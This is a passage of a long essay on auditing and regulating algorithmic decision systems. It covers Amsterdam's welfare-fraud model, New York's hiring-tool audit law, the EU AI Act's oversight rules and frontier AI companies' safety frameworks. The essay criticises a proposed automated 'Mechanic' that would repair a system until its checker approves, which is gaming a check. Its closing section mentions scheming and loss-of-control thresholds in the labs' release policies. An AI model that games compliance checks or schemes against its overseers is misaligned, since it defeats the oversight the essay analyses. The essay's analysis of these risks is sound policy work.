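Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias. The reweighting was tuned to old cases, and the applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones. A short pilot also produces few wrongly flagged people in some groups, so chance may have contributed. The model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no comparison. If caseworkers had screened a random half of the applications, the city would have learned much more.

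Published dates for the end of Smart Check differ, probably because they mark different steps. The register lists the pilot as running from April to July 2023, though this appears to be a plan, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The register's end date of September 2023 fits the later months. The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and it formally dropped the whole project in the autumn of 2024, about a year after the model stopped screening applicants.

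The assessments and the retest on old applications had suggested that the model was ready. Only live use showed that it wasn't, as hospitals had also found with the sepsis model. Amsterdam deserves credit for measuring its own failure and acting on it, since nothing forced it to check. Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

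### What New York's law requires

New York's Local Law 144 applies to software that screens people for jobs or promotions. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

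The audit has to report an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The women's impact ratio is

40% / 50% = 0.8.

For software that gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

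Like the first measure in the Amsterdam table, this ratio compares how often the software picks people from each group, regardless of whether those choices were correct. For Smart Check, where the good outcome is not being flagged, the ratio for non-Dutch applicants would be 46.96% / 65.42%, or 0.72. Calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing which rejected candidates would have done the job well, which is a great practical advantage, but the ratio cannot distinguish a biased tool from one that measures a real difference in qualifications.

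American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other pass mark. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.4 complies with the law by publishing that figure, and may keep using the software unchanged.

Other laws still forbid discrimination, so a poor result could lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. The federal protection rests on *disparate impact*, the principle that a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a group without being necessary for the job, even when nobody intended to discriminate. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law at work, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration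 is undermining this principle. She has a stake in defending the agency's approach, but she identifies a real weakness in New York's law, which relies on others to act on the test results.

### What employers published

A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, and only 11 employers had published both.

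The study could not show whether the other employers broke the law. Software falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so when an audit is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or never had to follow it. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

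Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these early reports were below 0.8, but the published audits may not be representative. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and they thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results, because the fines for one continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost far more. This is close to the proxy compliance that Burnat and Davidson modelled, because an employer that publishes honestly gives evidence to people who might sue it.

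Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, since each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to count. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

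In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, which makes many of the ratios unreliable. Suppose that 45 of 100 Black applicants advance, compared with 50% of the most successful group, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants left the question about race blank, and all of them were Black, then anywhere from 45 to 95 of the 150 Black applicants could have advanced, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

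Some of the audits contained no information about real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants. One audit used scores from a random-number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Employers may also rely on an audit that pools results from many companies, even if it contains little or no data of their own. For scoring software, the calculation uses the median score as the cut-off, although an employer may interview only the top few per cent.

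One auditor passed hiring tools, including some for which the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor gave a failing result.

### What an average hides

Pooling can conceal bias even when the data are complete. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and does the reverse for finance jobs. Overall it advances 100 of 200 from each group, so the impact ratio is 1, but within each job category one group has a ratio of 0.67.

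*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by one company, pymetrics, which had applicants play online games. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

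The company had tried to remove bias from each of its models, so carelessness does not obviously explain the results. The exact percentages may not hold for New York, because most applicants did not state their race and the employers were in many countries, but the method of checking matters more. Under American discrimination law, hiring is generally assessed one job at a time, because that is how employers hire. The city's guidance for Local Law 144 does not address the difference between a pooled ratio and a ratio for one position. In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, warns that employers, not vendors, bear the legal risk from a biased tool.

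When many employers buy from one vendor, the same person may be turned away everywhere. Impact ratios also cannot reveal this harm, so every one of those employers could have a clean audit. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce.

### Enforcement

The head of the department that enforces the law told the city council that her agency did not specialize in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said that there had been few complaints.

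In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one test caller who was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

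The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, but a few borderline cases could not explain a gap this large. The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or the technical help available from another city office.

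Both reviews also missed employers that had published no audit, because the 32 companies came from lists that outside researchers had made of employers with published audits. An employer that had published nothing therefore faced less scrutiny than one that had published a flawed report.

The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and check whether audits were up to date. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, create ways to find violations without a complaint, or investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits and benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account of what the city refused matters more than their advice to employers. Unless the city looked for employers that publish nothing, checking published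 audits more closely would mainly burden the companies that had tried to comply.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in January 2026, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists his early cases against delivery platforms and employment agencies, none of which concerned Local Law 144. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement of the law as quiet. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Stronger enforcement may well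 follow, but the law's first three years mostly show how a requirement works when few people check compliance.

### What outsiders could see

Amsterdam let outsiders see much more about one system than New York did about any of its tools. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it and returned the totals. These showed how often the model was wrong, and for which groups, across eight demographic comparisons at three stages of the project, before and after reweighting. The arrangement required trust, and when the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not reproduce all of its earlier figures. Even so, readers can check the argument about Smart Check in a way they cannot for most hiring software.

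New York's law produced much less detailed information about many more systems. In 86% of the audits, researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it, and in 62% they could not identify the job. The law did not require auditors to report whether rejected candidates were suitable. But it did make reports from 31 organisations public, and most of those organisations would probably never have invited journalists to inspect their code.

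That difference is the main argument for a fixed measure. Amsterdam chose its own standard in good faith, but a company with a product to sell could run the same four calculations and publish the most flattering one. A fixed measure prevents that and lets outsiders compare tools, as Gerchick and colleagues did. It may also deter some employers from using the tools at all. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some avoided them because of the law, even without enforcement. It is uncertain whether applicants benefited, because no law requires an audit of the human screeners who replace the software.

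New York's measure left auditors more discretion than it appeared to. An impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio that did, because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. They also had to decide which data to use and how much to pool. The city could settle most of these questions by requiring results for each position, at the cut-off the employer actually uses, in one public database. These changes would make the rule more prescriptive and improve it.

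A compulsory pass mark is a less attractive reform. By Goodhart's law, employers would look for the easiest way to reach 0.8, and pooling the right jobs together might be enough. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology who reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains the underlying problem in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. A calculation can show that software selects more men than women, but not whether there is a good reason for the difference, which population to compare the applicants with, or what happens to the women it rejects.

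It would be better to keep the fixed measure as a trigger for a written explanation. An employer with a low ratio would have to explain why the software measures something the job needs and what alternatives it had tried. People who know the job could write that explanation, and a regulator or a court could challenge it. Illinois has a more goal-based law, which since January 2026 has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect but doesn't prescribe an annual audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits, although courts may consider an employer's own bias testing. It is too early to tell whether either state's approach works better.

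### Whether to build the system at all

Some critics think governments should not use algorithms to look for welfare fraud, however carefully they test them. Weerts told Cursor that, in Amnesty International's view, the Dutch government has handled such systems so badly that it should perhaps stop using them. Other critics told Lighthouse Reports that some uses of AI may be fundamentally incompatible with human rights.

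Smart Check supports Amnesty's argument about competence. A wealthy city with good intentions, expert advice and an explainable model still built a system that was no better than its caseworkers. But the project had faults that another city could avoid, such as training data in which suspicious cases were several times too common and a pilot with no comparison group, so its failure does not prove that nobody can succeed. Cancelling the model also did not end unfair investigations in Amsterdam, because it left the screening to caseworkers who were biased too.

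Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks such systems could work in some cases if people did them properly. She thinks that keeping a model accurate and paying all the experts it needs may cost more than it saves, and suggests that governments might do more good by spending the money on preventing fraud.

The argument from rights is different because no test result could answer it. If it is wrong to score people for suspicion when they ask for help with their living costs, equal error rates do not make it right. People who accept some screening, by humans or machines, will not find this convincing. Fairness measures cannot settle that disagreement, so a city needs to decide whether scoring applicants is acceptable before it chooses a measure. Amsterdam did consult welfare recipients, but on the design of a system it was already building.

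## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment and human oversight

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model for bias. The law will eventually require a company that sells a similar model in the European Union to test it for bias, and the city that buys it will have duties too. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as *high-risk*. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

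The Act also requires people to oversee high-risk systems in use, so complying with it includes an obligation to use human judgement.

### The timetable

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or welfare. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

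A company that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but a CV-sorting tool for private employers might never have to. Its maker therefore has a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even when a redesign would make the tool more accurate, as a redesign did for Epic's sepsis model.

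In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same criticism of the delay, because the postponed requirements are mostly unchanged.

### A welfare tool, step by step

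Suppose a company sells cities a tool like Smart Check, which scores applications for benefits and flags some for investigation. The company is the provider and the city is the deployer. The main steps mix fixed rules with decisions that somebody has to make:

| Step | Fixed rule | Call for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Tools that help authorities decide who gets essential benefits are high-risk | Whether one of the exceptions applies |
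| Risk management | The provider must test the tool against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | Which thresholds to choose, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data | The provider must examine its data for bias | Whether the data represent the people and places the tool will serve |
| Documentation | The file must cover a set list of topics, and the tool must keep logs | How much detail a reviewer needs |
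| Conformity assessment | The provider assesses the tool itself | Whether the evidence satisfies each requirement |
| The city's duties | Follow the instructions, appoint overseers, keep logs for at least six months | Who is competent to oversee the tool, and when to stop using it |
| Fundamental-rights assessment | The city must complete it before first use and notify the authority | Who might suffer harm, and what to do about it |

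The exceptions in the first row cover systems that do not pose a significant risk because they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns or prepare material for someone else's assessment. These exceptions do not apply to any listed system that *profiles* people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour. The welfare tool does this, so it remains high-risk even if the company argues that it only prepares a file for a caseworker.

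A provider that claims an exception decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must write down its reasons and register the system in a public database. The 2026 amendment removed the short summary of those reasons from the public entry, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment. Outsiders will see that a company has claimed an exception, which they cannot see under New York's hiring law, but they will find the claim harder to challenge without the summary.

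For a system that stays in the high-risk category, the most important decisions come under risk management. The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and the accuracy to be appropriate, but gives no figure for either. A tool that wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants and one that wrongly flags 20% could both have complete documentation. The provider has to defend the levels it chose, and a regulator may disagree.

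Of the Act's requirements, the one on data comes closest to local validation. Training and test data must take account of the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where the system will operate, as far as the system's purpose requires. A careful reviewer applying this rule to Smart Check would have questioned the surplus of suspicious cases in its training data. But the duty falls on the provider, which may sell the same tool to 50 cities and know little about most of them.

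For most of the listed uses, including welfare and hiring, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system, and no outside body checks the result. The mark on a welfare tool is therefore the company's own statement that it complied. The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition. The provider can assess its own system only if it has applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an outside organisation authorised to carry out assessments. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often involves an outside body.

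The city must then assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. It must describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool could affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and how people can complain. These are good questions, and the city is the right organisation to answer them. The EU's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, and the amendment lets cities paste in relevant parts of their data-protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work but also makes it easier to complete the questionnaire without consulting a caseworker.

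The Act does not expressly require the city to test the tool on its own applicants before launch. A city that did just what the Act lists could therefore miss the kind of problem that Amsterdam found only in its live pilot.

### Missing standards

A provider can show that its system complies with the Act by following *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the provider follows a standard whose reference appears in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This *presumption of conformity* means the provider does not have to justify its own method in detail, though authorities can still show that the system falls short.

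Those standards are late. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI, in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Official Journal lists a standard, not when the standards bodies publish it.

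Even a complete set of standards would leave open how many errors are acceptable. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general AI standard can require providers to measure errors but can't set one limit for every sector. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation could be intolerable in medical diagnosis. The risk also depends on how staff respond to the output and what happens after a false alarm, which a standard for the software alone doesn't cover.

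They propose general standards to define the tests and the structure of the evidence, and sector standards to add the thresholds. For example, a standard for clinical triage could set a minimum share of urgent cases that a model must catch at a stated disease rate.

This would work better in some sectors than in others. Regulators and professions in medicine and aviation have argued about acceptable risk for decades, but there is no comparable tradition of deciding how many honest welfare applicants a city may investigate. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that where two authorities share responsibility, each may assume the other is checking.

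### Certifying against a number

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to state the number openly. In their proposal, an authority first sets a maximum failure probability, δ, and a range of input changes, ε, that the system must withstand, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. The developer then tests the system in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of inputs that the system classifies correctly.
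2. Make many slightly altered copies of each, within the range ε.
3. Record the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, try a mathematical transformation to make them fit, then use the curve to estimate how often a small change would produce a wrong answer.
5. Average the estimates and add a margin for sampling error.

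The system passes if the average plus the margin is no higher than δ. The tester needs no access to the model's inner workings, so an outside body could repeat the test on a commercial product.

On small aviation networks of about 300 neurons, where the true figure can be calculated exactly, the method's estimates were within 1% of it. But the bell-curve assumption often fails for language models when the changes are typing errors. In one such test the estimates were still close to the true figure, but the formal guarantee does not hold when the assumption fails. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of changes until the scores fit a bell curve, which could mean certifying the system for the conditions that are easiest to analyse.

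Their worked example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, borrowed from aviation. They don't report results from a real system, and the arithmetic suggests that nobody could obtain them this way. They use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality for the margin. To keep the margin below *t* with 99% confidence, the tester needs about

*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²) ≈ 2.3 / *t*²

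independent sample images. A limit of 1% would take about 23,000 images, which is practical. But even if the measured failure rate were zero and each image stood for an hour of driving, a limit of one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, that is roughly 73,000 years. Levy and Perl accept that the formula is very conservative, and a different one would need far fewer, though still billions.

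A more basic limitation is that the test starts from inputs the system already gets right, so it measures how often a small disturbance spoils a correct answer. If the braking system fails to recognise one pedestrian in 20 in clear conditions, those pedestrians are left out of the sample. For the welfare tool, the certificate would show whether a slightly different rent figure changes the score, but not whether the flag was justified. Levy and Perl state that it does not cover fairness or unfamiliar inputs.

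The best part of the proposal is that it separates the two decisions. Under the current Act, a provider can quietly settle the acceptable failure rate while choosing a threshold. Levy and Perl would make a public authority set that rate first, in a process where the people affected could object. This reform doesn't depend on their statistics. It still requires judgement, because someone must choose δ and ε, and a poor choice of ε would produce a precise certificate for the wrong conditions.

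Levy and Perl use aviation as their model, and cite a 2011 claim that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's standard. The software in the later 737 MAX crashes largely met its specification, which shows that certification can miss serious hazards.

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, think a list of requirements is insufficient for AI safety components, because engineers cannot trace each requirement to a specific part of a neural network. They propose that providers write a safety case and attach monitors to its claims. If a person-detection system missed someone in, say, five successive frames, the monitor would signal that a claim had failed and engineers would look for the cause. A welfare office could similarly track how often investigators find nothing wrong with flagged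 applicants. If that share rose above the figure the provider gave, the office would have a definite reason to stop and ask why.

### What developers thought of the requirements

Software developers will have to carry out the standards, whatever they eventually contain. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at a small German AI company in November 2025. Three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner discussed 14 requirements drawn from the Act, then agreed where to place each on a chart of effort and impact.

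They put technical documentation, data governance and risk management in the chart's "Money Pit" corner, for high effort and low impact. They thought logging was worth the effort because they already wanted a way to trace faults that customers reported. In a survey afterwards, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements competed with product improvements for time and money.

The study is very small, and Jarvers was the company's own AI governance officer. None of the company's products was high-risk, so the developers were preparing for duties they might never have. Their doubts about data governance arose partly because they built on other companies' models instead of training their own. We can't infer from the result how providers in general will behave.

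The explanation is still plausible. The developers valued requirements that helped them or their users, and gave low ratings to those that seemed to serve auditors. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos think people will treat such work as box-ticking unless they see its purpose, much as happened with the Nimrod's safety case.

But developers are poor judges of what documentation is worth to other people. A rejected applicant's lawyer may need the record of how the provider chose its threshold, and the provider has little reason to value that record. Low ratings from developers are a reason to explain the requirements better and remove duplication, but they are weak evidence that the public would be as safe without the requirements.

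### The case for shared requirements

Bisconti and Galisai make the best practical argument for standards. Without them, every provider would invent its own proof of safety, and every assessor would have to work out what each proof meant. Shared test methods and a common file structure let a regulator compare two welfare tools or notice that a new version is worse than the old one. New York's loosely defined bias audits made such comparisons much harder.

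The duties are also enforceable. Once they apply, a provider that breaks the main high-risk requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. A city that relied on a provider's good judgement would have no comparable remedy.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that people will not be able to do all this checking by hand. AI systems may contain dozens of models and change constantly, so a manual assessment can be out of date by the time it is finished. They cite an estimate that complying with the Act could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost. They propose software in which an "Inspector" compares the system with the law and reports any fault, and a "Mechanic" fixes the fault by changing the data, model or documents. The cycle repeats until the Inspector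 finds no faults.

This is a blueprint with acknowledged open problems, such as how to verify information from outside suppliers. Some of the work suits software, which could detect that logging has stopped or that the documentation describes an older model. Automating these checks cheaply would help small companies most.

The automatic repairs are riskier. A Mechanic that keeps changing a system until the Inspector approves is treating a measure as a target, which Goodhart warned about. If the Inspector checks whether the data represent the city's applicants by comparing ages and postcodes, the Mechanic will fix ages and postcodes but won't account for a recent change in the city's rules on shared housing. Marino and Lane want repaired systems to be ready for automatic release, because waiting for a person to test them would lose some of the speed. For a system that affects people's livelihoods,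 a person should approve any repair that changes its decisions.

### Human judgement as a legal duty

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

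The human oversight requirement is a goal-based rule, and it is hard to inspect. An official can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it at the right moment. In the German workshop, human oversight was rated as low effort and high impact, or close to it. The company had already built human review into its product, so its first action was to document this with screenshots and workflow diagrams. That may have been reasonable for a low-risk product, but in a welfare office, similar screenshots would be little evidence of whether staff catch errors.

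Article 14 also has one fixed rule, which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Compliance is easy to check, but the second person adds less protection than it seems if both are looking at the same persuasive match, and the Nimrod's safeguards failed together for a similar reason.

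In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and found two faults. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. They defer to bad algorithmic advice, override good advice and often fail to tell the two apart. Second, the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so a government can adopt it without fixing it and then blame the employee who failed to catch the mistake.

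Green's second point is a version of the claim that compliance displaces judgement. A city council might spend less time asking whether to score welfare applicants at all if it knows a caseworker will review every flagged applicant. This is plausible, but his review of policies could not show how often it happens. His first point is easier to test.

### Do overseers catch errors?

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors were offered sound advice, and the other half were offered advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Doctors offered sound advice scored 85% on average, and the others scored 73%. The trial was small, and real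 advice is rarely wrong half the time. But rarer errors would probably make doctors less watchful, and these doctors had more training than many deployers will provide.

In a larger 2025 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark the errors. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it, and attitude towards AI predicted performance better than age or other personal characteristics did. The participants were not professionals with careers at stake, but the effect of the extra work should concern any office where staff must fill in a form to override the software.

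Bias is even harder to catch. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A recruiter who sees one candidate at a time cannot notice that the software rejects women more often than men, because the pattern appears only when someone adds up the results.

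Human oversight has a better record when people are better than the AI at the task. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, though they usually did better than people working without AI. The combination outperformed both when people were better at the task than the AI. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce accuracy.

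This fits Meehl's research on overrides. A caseworker who rescores the same 15 inputs is unlikely to improve on the software, but one who knows that a local employer has just paid its staff two months late can explain a bank statement that the software treats as suspicious.

### What makes oversight work

An overseer therefore needs information that the system lacks, and enough time to use it. The order of work matters too. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw the advice. Simply adding an explanation worked less well. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, so a deployer that chooses software based on staff preferences may choose badly.

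Dismissing a system's flag should take no more work than confirming it. If a caseworker must write a paragraph to dismiss a flag but can confirm it with a click, the office should expect too many confirmations. It could ask for one sentence for either decision, or drop the paragraph and review a sample of decisions later.

Someone also has to review applications that Smart Check does not flag. Smart Check would probably have missed more than half of the applications that merited investigation, and an overseer who reviews only flagged applications will never see those cases. Reviewing cases individually will not reveal discrimination either, so the office needs someone who can see all the cases to count errors by group regularly.

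A deployer can measure whether its overseers catch mistakes. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans and recording which ones the screeners notice. A welfare office could add closed cases known to have been wrongly flagged to its review queue, while making sure that the test harms no real applicant. If staff caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish useful oversight from a formality, and even a small office could collect 100 cases over a few months.

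Green proposes something similar for institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and the public could then reject the plan. This would strengthen Article 14 considerably. The Act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum rate for catching errors and doesn't expressly require anyone to measure it. A rule that deployers must measure and report this rate would be prescriptive and easy to inspect, and it would show whether the people responsible for oversight were exercising judgement.

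The overseers also need their concerns to lead to action, as the nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts did at Michigan.

Applicants may know the most about their own cases. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them. An applicant who learns that an unusual deposit triggered the investigation can produce an employer's letter explaining it. But this right applies only after a decision, so it can't spare an honest applicant the investigation.

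## Frontier AI models: fixed safety criteria and release decisions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Customers use the same model to write software, ask about symptoms and handle their accounts, so these companies cannot describe where it will be used in the way that a company selling a welfare tool can describe the office that will use it. The people who decide on a release know the model well but know little about most of the settings where it will be used. They rely on internal tests and criteria they wrote themselves, and they exercise a good deal of discretion over both.

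### What the companies fix in advance

Each company publishes a framework that names dangerous abilities and the steps the company will take if a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, as well as plans for oversight and for updating the policies.

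OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own policy, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The governance framework covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It counts a harm as severe if, for example, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident.

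OpenAI tests its models before release and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a higher risk tier. It writes that its finding about the tier also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. OpenAI has sometimes used this discretion cautiously, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. But the same wording would let less cautious managers explain away a bad score.

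The thresholds need interpretation too. A model reaches Critical, the highest cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Nobody has said how many systems count as "many", which is another example of Hart's open texture. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that its Astra model might have reached Critical. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. The company released the model in September with stronger safeguards. Crossing the threshold meant that the model needed more protection, but people still had to decide how much was enough. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

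DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend). DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models built before the next round of tests will not reach the critical level either.

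Anthropic has moved furthest away from fixed commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally promised a pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models, regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise and relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. That may be right, but outsiders now have to judge the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, whereas before they could have checked whether it kept its promise.

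| Company | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk tiers, and test scores that signal a possible crossing | Whether the model has crossed, and whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, alert thresholds and regular testing | Whether the argument for safety is good enough |
| Anthropic | Published safety goals and regular risk reports | Whether the reported risks justify going ahead |

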